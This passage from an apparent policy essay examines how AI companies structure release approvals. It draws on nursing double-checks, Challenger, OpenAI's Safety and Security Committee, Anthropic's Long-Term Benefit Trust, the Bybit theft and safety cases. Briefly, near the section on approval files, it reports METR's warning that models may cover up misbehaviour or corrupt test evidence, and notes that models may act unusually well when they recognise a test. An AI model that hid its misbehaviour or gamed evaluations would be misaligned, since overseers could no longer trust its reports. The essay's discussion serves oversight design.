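The evidence is far from confirming this. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

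One reason may be that the second check is seldom independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "five millilitres, right?" and the second compares that answer with the label. The second nurse is then likely to see what she expects. Only three of the studies in the review reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

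Westbrook and colleagues distinguished primed checks from independent ones in a 2021 study of a children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of those a primed check and just 1%, or 36 doses, an independent one. Error rates did not differ significantly between the required checks that were done and those that were skipped. We can learn little about independent checks from this result, because 36 are too few to judge.

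For the other doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague to double-check, and errors were less likely when they did. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and the colleague takes it more seriously than one of many routine requests. But the study was observational, so nurses who chose to double-check may have differed in other ways. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

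Double-checking does somewhat better in randomised trials. In an older Australian trial on geriatric wards, the error rate was about 2.1 per thousand doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. In 2018, Douglass and colleagues gave nurses a simulated patient and planted two mistakes. All the pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses working alone. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%, but there were so few nurses that this difference could be chance.

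A second check can work, at least for errors that are visible to anyone who looks, but it does much less when the second person only confirms the first person's answer. A security chief who receives a finished memo headed "Recommendation: approve" is like a nurse who is asked to confirm a dose with "five millilitres, right?" In an independent check, the security chief would get the test results first and write down her own conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

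### More guards, less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more general case against simply adding people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that more guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure, for three reasons.

One problem with adding guards is that each new guard might be working for the other side. Suppose one guard in a hundred is disloyal, and a single disloyal guard can let thieves in. The chance of having at least one disloyal guard is 4.9% with five guards and 9.6% with ten. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984, and adding a third with the same loyalties would not have protected her.

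The second reason is shirking. Guards who know that others are on duty may pay less attention. In an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968), students talked over an intercom, and one of the voices they heard, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, 31% did. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

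Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because the extra protection makes them feel acceptable. A product team might submit a half-tested model because it assumes five approvers will catch anything serious.

However, a guard has a weapon and a key, so a disloyal one may be able to defeat the whole system alone. An extra approver under a unanimity rule gains only the power to block a release. If one approver in a hundred is disloyal and two must both sign, the chance that both are disloyal is one in ten thousand, provided their loyalties are independent. Sagan's insider argument therefore applies strongly to giving more people access to a model's weights, but only weakly to asking more people to approve its release, unless the approvers share a common cause.

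Shirking is harder to address, because approvers do know that others will look. The usual remedy is to make each person responsible for something specific. The students at the intercom had no assigned duty, and no one would have asked them to explain why they did nothing. If the rule makes the head of security alone responsible for confirming the security tests, she can't assume that the head of research has done it. The rule could keep some overlap by assigning each important test to two people and recording what each of them examined.

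### The night before Challenger

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 needed several layers of approval. Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had to declare them ready, and then three levels of NASA management had to agree. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the boosters had failed in the cold.

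The presidential inquiry led by William Rogers found that on the evening before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked the reasoning. One, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

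Thiokol therefore had what amounted to a veto, and was using it. The company then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Three of the four managers were ready to launch. The fourth was Robert Lund, the head of engineering, who had presented the recommendation against it. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. The managers had no new data. They returned to the call and recommended the launch, which one of them confirmed in a signed statement.

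The two higher levels of NASA management never learned of any objection. They approved the launch believing the contractor had supported it all along.

Thiokol's veto failed because the company's managers held it, and the engineers who understood the danger could only advise them. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views. Only the final answer went up the chain, so the later approvals added no protection. The launch formally needed four levels of approval, but once Marshall wanted to go ahead, the outcome depended on one man, whose boss was in the room.

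The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the view that managers overruled safety for money. She argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal after flights that returned safely. On her account, the managers broke no rules and believed the launch was an acceptable risk, which makes the disaster closer to honest error than to capture. The engineers' presentation was also weaker than it could have been because, as the commission pointed out, it left out flights without damage. With those included, all four of the coldest flights had shown O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

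Vaughan's explanation and the commission's can both be partly right. Better charts might have persuaded an open-minded manager. But the engineers had persuaded their company to say no even with the charts they had, and the company reversed that decision only after a private meeting. Thiokol was also somewhat overconfident in redundancy. Each joint had two O-rings, and Thiokol's revised statement relied on the second if the first failed, but the same cold affected both.

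### What carries over to AI releases

Nurses give thousands of doses, so a hospital can measure whether its checks work. An AI company might release only eight models a year. Suppose one in ten of the models submitted is unsafe and the committee approves a fifth of those. The committee has a 45% chance of going five years without an unsafe release. A committee that approves half of the unsafe models still has a 13% chance. These figures also assume that people notice an unsafe release promptly, but harm from a model could take months to appear or to trace back. A few good years are therefore very weak evidence that a sign-off rule works.

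A company can learn faster by planting mistakes, as Douglass and colleagues did. Someone outside the product team could prepare a mock approval file for an invented model, with a failed safeguard buried in an appendix, and count how many approvers find it. Ten exercises would show more about how carefully the committee reads than ten ordinary releases. They wouldn't show whether approvers would refuse a real model worth billions of dollars, and approvers may read more carefully if they suspect a drill.

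Slow feedback also makes the lessons about discussion more important, because a committee that has got used to agreeing may not learn of its mistakes for years. Recording separate judgements before the meeting won't protect a refusal on its own. Schickora's officials voted separately first, and most of those who disagreed still ended up with a corrupt deal. Thiokol put its objection in writing before reversing it. So the rule has to cover what happens to a refusal after the first vote.

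A rule could let an approver withdraw a refusal only if she states what new evidence or repair changed her mind, and could require that everyone who approves after her see the original refusal. Under such a rule, Lund would have had to explain what had changed his mind within half an hour, and NASA's senior managers would have read both his answers. The rule also has to let an approver withdraw a refusal because she misread a test, or a mistaken refusal could hold up a safe model for weeks. An executive could exploit that exception by pressing her to call her objection a misreading, but she would have to sign a specific claim about the test, which other people could check.

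## Keeping approvers independent of the people they check

Robert Lund withdrew his recommendation against launching Challenger while his boss was in the room. An approver depends on anyone who can reward, punish or replace her. She may also agree with that person so readily that they never need to use that power. A company can reduce most kinds of dependence, but it usually has to give up some speed, money or expertise.

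### One officer and three approvers

Suppose three approvers must all agree to a release, and someone who wants to release an unsafe model has a 30% chance of swaying each one. If the approvers are independent, the chance of getting all three signatures is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Now suppose one officer, perhaps the chief operating officer, appointed two of the three approvers. Suppose also, for simplicity, that these two give in if and only if the officer does. Capture then requires swaying only the officer and the third approver, so it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the officer appointed all three, the probability rises to 30%, the same as with a single approver.

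These figures may be too kind to the rule, because the officer is often the person who wants the release. In that case nobody has to sway him, and the chance of capture is higher:

| Approvers the officer controls | Someone has to sway the officer | The officer already wants the release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| One | 2.7% | 9% |
| Two | 9% | 30% |
| Three | 30% | 100% |

Real appointees sometimes defy the person who chose them. If each goes along with a swayed officer 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of capture when one officer appoints all three is 15.4%. That is about half the original figure but still more than five times the chance with independent approvers.

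### Appointment and removal

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the officer choose the approvers. Judging by the table, it would be better still to have different people choose different approvers. If the chief executive picks one, the independent directors pick another and an outside institution picks the third, no single person controls more than one signature. The drawbacks are that outsiders may be poor judges of competence and that vacancies take longer to fill. Someone must also appoint the people who choose the approvers, so the company has only moved the problem unless those people are harder to sway.

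Protecting approvers from dismissal can make up for many flaws in how they are appointed. American presidents choose federal judges but can't dismiss them, and judges do rule against the presidents who chose them. Short renewable terms, like those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, weaken this protection, because a member who objects to a launch late in a one-year term may be replaced before the next launch.

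A single term of three or four years would remove that worry, as long as only the board could end it early, and only for stated reasons such as incapacity or misconduct. But the company would have to keep a lazy or obstructive approver for longer. If it allows dismissal for poor performance, executives can describe an unwelcome refusal as poor performance. A rule against dismissing an approver because of a vote won't stop every pretext, but it gives the approver grounds to contest a dismissal.

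### Pay and equity

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 shows how large the financial stakes can be. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives an opening price of $111.50 and a first-day close of $97.17. His holding was worth about $23.8 billion at the close, roughly $3.5 billion less than at the opening. If news of a delayed model cut the price by 5%, he would lose about $1.2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally stand to lose, but they would still have billions at stake.

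Staff approvers have the same kind of financial interest, though their holdings are smaller. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that the listing will create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. If every approver is one of them, the share price is a shared influence on their decisions, however carefully the company has separated their appointments.

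Shares can also make their owners cautious, since a disaster would destroy much of the shares' value, but this depends on when the owners can sell. Most existing holders of Anthropic shares have to wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to 365, although other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who can sell in May 2027 gains from a well-received launch in April, even if the model does serious harm that autumn.

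The evidence on how much financial stakes matter is mixed. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after listing, so very large holdings don't always prevent a delay. In Weisel and Shalvi's dice game, fixing one player's pay reduced lying but didn't end it.

A company can pay approvers a fixed salary, with no launch bonus, and have them sell their shares when they take the post. It could instead let them keep the shares but forbid them to sell until several years after the last release they approved. A blind trust would not help if it kept holding the same stock. But a senior engineer might have to give up tens of millions of dollars to become an approver. Many of the best candidates would decline, and the company would have to pay the others a lot of cash.

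### Careers, friends and shared beliefs

An approver who has no shares may still want a promotion. The company can have someone outside the product teams write her appraisals, and guarantee her a job at the same grade when her term ends. It can also bar her from joining a product team for a year afterwards, so that nobody can offer her a job there in exchange for her signature. Each restriction makes the post less attractive to ambitious people in mid-career.

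Another solution is to appoint people whose careers don't depend on the company. A professor can go back to her university, and a retired general already has his pension. Such people usually serve part-time, though, and a general who retired five years ago may know little about how current models fail. Academics also aren't fully independent, since many want research money or model access from the companies they assess.

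Friendships between approvers and the people they check are harder to regulate. Rules can require approvers to disclose close relationships, step aside where necessary, and rotate out before they grow too comfortable. But rotation removes people just as they have learned how the company works, and the field is so small that banning approvers from reviewing former colleagues' work could leave hardly anyone qualified.

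Approvers cannot recuse themselves from their own beliefs. In the interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (WBOI, 2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner said that the leading developers are "locked in a race" and questioned whether the public can trust a company to think about risk as the public would like when a competitor is "breathing down their neck". If three approvers all believe that a rival will release something worse next month, they have the same reason to approve, even if three different bodies appointed them.

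The best remedy is probably to appoint at least one person who doubts that reasoning. Asking a believer to argue the other side is easier, but her colleagues know she doesn't mean it. A real sceptic will cause more arguments and delay some good releases. She may also share a belief with the people who chose her, such as that almost any frontier model is too dangerous to release.

### What a less expert outsider is worth

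An outsider who understands less than the person she replaces can still be a good trade. Take three insiders who each pass 20% of unsafe models by honest mistake. One officer controls all three, and someone sways him 30% of the time. They approve an unsafe model with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 30.6%

Suppose an outsider replaces one insider. She makes twice as many honest mistakes, passing 40% of unsafe models, but can be swayed only 5% of the time. She passes an unsafe model with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%. The two remaining insiders both pass it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2², or 32.8%. All three therefore approve it 14.1% of the time, less than half as often as before.

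If the three insiders had been independent of one another, each with a 30% chance of being swayed, they would have approved an unsafe model 8.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with the same outsider lowers this only to 8.3%. So replacing an insider with an outsider helps a lot when one person controls the approvers, but very little when they are already independent.

The less expert outsider may also refuse more safe models. If, when nobody is applying pressure, she wrongly refuses 20% of them and each insider 10%, the share of safe models that the company holds back rises from 27% to 35%. The company can make up for some of the lost expertise by letting her hire her own technical staff.

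### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman and people who worked under him held six of the nine seats. SD Times listed the members as four directors (Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five experts from OpenAI's staff (Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki). The committee's first job was to evaluate the company's safety processes over 90 days and report to the board, so its role at that point was advisory.

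In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with the power to delay a release until the company had met safety conditions, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman and the staff members left. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and served with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

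The change made the committee much more independent, but it also removed much of its expertise. The five employees who left the committee included the company's heads of security, safety systems and preparedness. Of the four people who remained, only Kolter had made his career in machine-learning research.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, made Kolter's oversight part of their terms for letting the company reorganise. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would control the new corporation. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. It also agreed that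 Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and that he could attend all the company's board meetings and see the information the board received about safety decisions.

Under the undertakings, the SSC stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's other rules would permit. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. This notice requirement may protect the committee's independence the most, because executives who wanted to weaken the SSC would first have to tell an elected official who doesn't work for them.

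Kolter described the power more modestly, telling the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and said the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had. Under either description, a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. If its four members decide by majority, three must vote to halt a release, so an executive who wants to launch needs only two of them not to. At the time of the undertakings, the three members other than Kolter sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

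There is no public record of the SSC stopping anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Two news accounts of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026 don't mention the SSC. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced.

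OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have acted in private, or executives may have delayed the model because they expected the committee to object. A veto can work well without being used, but outsiders can't tell whether a committee that has never refused a release had no need to or would never do so. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the committee's interventions without revealing what they concerned.

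### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to keep its directors independent by letting outsiders choose most of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the company sold shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value, and through it "generally has the authority to elect and remove" four of the seven directors.

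The trust's power over any particular release is therefore indirect, which reconciles press descriptions that seem to conflict. CNA says the trust advises leadership on major decisions, while Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. But it can elect directors who will dismiss him, or who will vote against a launch if one comes before them.

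The trustees can act on a problem only by persuading or replacing directors, which is slow, so they need early warning. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The regular briefings introduced in version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy also help, and the external reviews let the trustees learn about a problem from someone other than the executives.

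Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Other trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The chief executive can't simply replace a trustee he disagrees with, but the other trustees can decline to re-elect her, so a trustee at odds with her colleagues has at most a year of security. As loops points out, the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, may contain further rules on selection.

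A trust of this kind also has to use its power. The director Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported on 7 October that the seat was still vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties. For about five months, the trust had a majority of the board's seats but not of its sitting directors, and Dario Amodei could have won any vote in which the other two stockholder-elected directors supported him.

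### The founders' share

The listing gave the founders a formal source of power alongside the trust's. Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Members of the public who buy Class A shares can't outvote it, even together. This protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases, but it also prevents investors from restraining the founders.

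Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share. If a simple majority decides, four people currently control it. The arrangement ends 450 days after the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If only three founders were left, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote for as long as the third stayed.

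As a side effect, the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The trust still elects its own directors, so her seat probably matters more for the other three directors. Neither member of the separate board committee on safety and risk, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, is a founder.

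### Can the trust stand up to the company?

Critics have doubted the trust since Anthropic announced it in 2023, mainly because, as the company said then, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors might use this power.

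After the listing, insiders are the people to watch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders vote on a few special matters through another class of stock, Class E. These votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing has little say. Those who have pledged a lot won't get rich from the pledged shares, but the causes they care about will receive more if the share price rises.

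thezvi also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The named trustees give this some support, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The trust's first members included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, but he left in 2024. A trustee who knows a great deal about central banking or epidemics may be very hard to intimidate and still not see what is wrong with a Risk Report.

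Anthropic replied in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that it needed a way to correct mistakes. In the 2026 filing, the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" and describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for flexibility is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors, and whom nobody can overrule, would themselves be a small group in control of a very powerful company. If they decide by majority, three of them could replace most of the board.

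The weakness is that the founders have the largest say in overruling Anthropic's trust, which exists partly to check them. Anthropic could keep the override's flexibility and avoid much of this problem by also requiring the consent of someone outside the company, such as a court. OpenAI's promise to notify an attorney general is a weaker version of the same idea.

### November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal independence as a sign-off rule could require. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, investors had no vote, and the independent directors held no shares. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman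 as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

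On one reading, OpenAI's board was captured. The directors used a power that was clearly theirs, but people with no formal say got the decision reversed in under five days and most of the directors replaced. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The signatures on the letter weren't independent judgements, since most of the staff had money at stake and could see their colleagues signing. If this reading is right, the people who could take OpenAI's staff and computing power elsewhere really controlled the company.

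On the other reading, the board was the small group of insiders, not the more than 700 people who opposed it. Four directors dismissed the head of one of the world's most important companies with almost no warning to its staff or its largest investor, and then wouldn't explain why in any detail. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and his conduct did not require his removal. The summary also says the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. It isn't a neutral source, because a new board published it without releasing the full report. Still, nobody disputes that the directors acted quickly and in secret.

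Both readings seem largely right. The directors decided alone and explained too little, so they had hardly any allies when the pressure came. That pressure would probably have been severe even if they had explained themselves well, because the staff's money and jobs were at risk. The directors were also dismissing a chief executive, which is a far bigger step than refusing a release. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra without anything like the revolt of 2023. But if a chief executive ignores an approver's refusal, the approver has to rely on the board's power to remove the chief executive, and OpenAI's board lost when it tried to use that power in 2023.

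If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a release, the dispute would run differently from the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff had no vote and had to threaten to quit. If thezvi reads the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting, without having to risk their jobs. Amazon and Google have little or no voting power at Anthropic, but neither did Microsoft at OpenAI. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to buy about $110 billion of computing from each of them.

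A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation and leaves a record, but it also makes the trust easier to overrule. To help the trust's directors hold out against a popular chief executive, Anthropic could require two votes, some weeks apart, to overrule the trust, and have the trustees' reasons sent to every voter before the first. In 2023, a few weeks would have given OpenAI's directors time to explain themselves and its employees time to decide whether they agreed.

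## Giving approvers the facts

Approvers who are independent of the chief executive can still do what he wants, because they can judge a model only by what they know about it. Suppose three different bodies appointed the three approvers, nobody can dismiss them, and they own no shares. The evaluation team has found that the filter for questions about biological weapons misses 5% of dangerous requests. An assistant to the head of product compiles the approval file and averages that result with nine easier tests in which the filter missed nothing. The miss rate in the file is therefore 0.5%, and all three approvers sign, though each would have refused at 5%.

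The average is correct, so the assistant didn't lie. But whoever prepares the file also chooses which tests to include, which older model to compare the new one with, what to put in an appendix, and when to send it out. All the approvers rely on the same file, so requiring more approvals doesn't protect against a misleading one. If nobody else can check the file, the smallest group able to decide the outcome may be one person who isn't an approver.

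### What Bybit's signers saw

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest known cryptocurrency theft up to then. The money was in a "cold wallet", which Bybit used for storage rather than daily business, and several people had to sign any transfer out of it.

The signers worked through a web page run by another company, Safe. According to Sygnia and Verichains, the security firms that investigated for Bybit, hackers altered the page's code on Safe's servers on 19 February so that it would behave differently when Bybit used it. Two days later, the signers opened the page to approve a routine transfer to one of Bybit's everyday wallets. The page displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their signing devices, one that gave the hackers control of the cold wallet. The devices showed only technical code, and Bybit's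 chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, later said he hadn't checked it closely. The hackers emptied the wallet. They restored the page's original code about two minutes after the fraudulent transaction. The FBI blamed North Korea.

The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Every signature was genuine, nobody had bribed or threatened the signers, and ten more people looking at the same page would probably have signed too. One signer could have saved the money by using separate software, on a separate computer, to work out what the code on the device meant.

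For a release committee, the equivalent is an approver who gets results directly from the system that ran the tests. Her job is harder than that of Bybit's signers, who had to verify only one transaction, and she can't rerun every test. If someone has altered ten of 200 reported results and she reruns 20 tests at random, she has a 66% chance of hitting at least one altered result. If only the one result that mattered was altered, her chance is 10%. She should therefore rerun the tests that the case for release depends on most, and add a few random ones to discourage large-scale forgery.

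The model could also corrupt the evidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned about AI systems that cover up their misbehaviour (*Updates*). METR wants developers to protect the tools they use to observe models as security-critical infrastructure. OpenAI's September training guidelines recommend write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents, according to The Indian Express. A company could store its test results the same way, so that approvers can compare the file with records that nobody has been able to edit.

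### What belongs in the file

An approval file should contain at least five things:

- **Capability results.** These should cover the version the company wants to release and show how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. They should also say whether the model seemed to recognise that it was in a test, since it might then have behaved unusually well.
- **Safeguard tests.** The approvers need to know who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what tools, and they need counts of what got through as well as averages.
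- **The strongest case against release.** Someone who didn't write the case in favour should write it, with the same access to the evidence.
- **Known gaps.** These include tests that the team skipped, cut short or ran only on an earlier version.
- **Dissent in the dissenters' own words.** An engineer who wrote "I would not ship this" shouldn't find that the file says "some concerns remain about robustness".

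The last item would have mattered before the Challenger launch, when NASA's senior managers received Thiokol's final recommendation without the engineers' objections.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team internally reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of the review. Internal critics know where the evidence is weak, but they work for the company whose argument they are criticizing. Showing their draft to outsiders makes it harder for anyone to tone it down later.

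A file with all of this could easily run to 300 pages, and most approvers will read the summary first. Whoever writes the summary therefore has much of the power over the decision that the full file was meant to remove. A company could have two people write a page each, one for release and one against, and let neither edit the other's. This takes little work, though it may make an easy decision look closer than it is.

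### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators and operators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft.

A developer might claim that offering a model through a website won't give amateurs much help with biological weapons. It might support this with three narrower claims: the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, and nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter. Test results support the first claim, account records the second, and a security audit the third.

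An approver who gets only the test results has little basis for deciding whether blocking 95% of dangerous requests is good enough. The safety case shows her what the answer depends on. A user who could keep asking would have an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 40 requests. If the company closes his account after three blocked requests, his chance is 14%. This calculation assumes that each request has the same independent chance of getting through and that he can't open another account. The approver can now ask how the company knows that he can't, which she might not have thought to ask from the test results alone.

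A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Approvers who are given only test results tend to look for something alarming and sign if they don't find it. If a test is missing from a safety case, a step in the argument has no support, and the developer has to fill the gap. This will delay some releases that would have been fine.

Safety cases have failed badly before. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it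 had flown for over thirty years. Those involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief, and an AI company that has released a dozen models without disaster could easily do the same.

AI developers also have weaker evidence to argue from than aircraft makers do. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its September guidelines, The Indian Express reported. The company acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can appear at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't require a safety case for a release.

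Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest thing in regular use. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research, and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The updated review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

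METR's finding showed that outsiders can find faults in a safety argument when they see most of the evidence. It didn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because a poor argument can still have a true conclusion. But customers had been using the model for about three months by then, and approvers would have needed the review in February.

### Time to test and time to read

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the launch date. It had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team said the week was tight but long enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners but that the launch had been stressful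 for its teams.

According to these accounts, the tests did take place, so the most serious criticism is that nobody had time to follow up an odd result. The party invitations may have mattered as much as the short week for testing. Once a company has told its staff, its partners and perhaps the press when a model will come out, an approver who asks for another week is asking it to miss a date it has promised.

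The evidence about o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is better because some of it comes from a named tester. The *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that some testers had less than a week with the model, while GPT-4's testers had six months. METR wrote publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, giving the model only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. This answers a different complaint, that testers see only unfinished models.

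In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting the work short to keep up with competitors. The three-day delay in Anthropic's 2024 evaluations is a small example of taking more time instead, since Anthropic says its teams used the delay to improve how they drew out the model's abilities.

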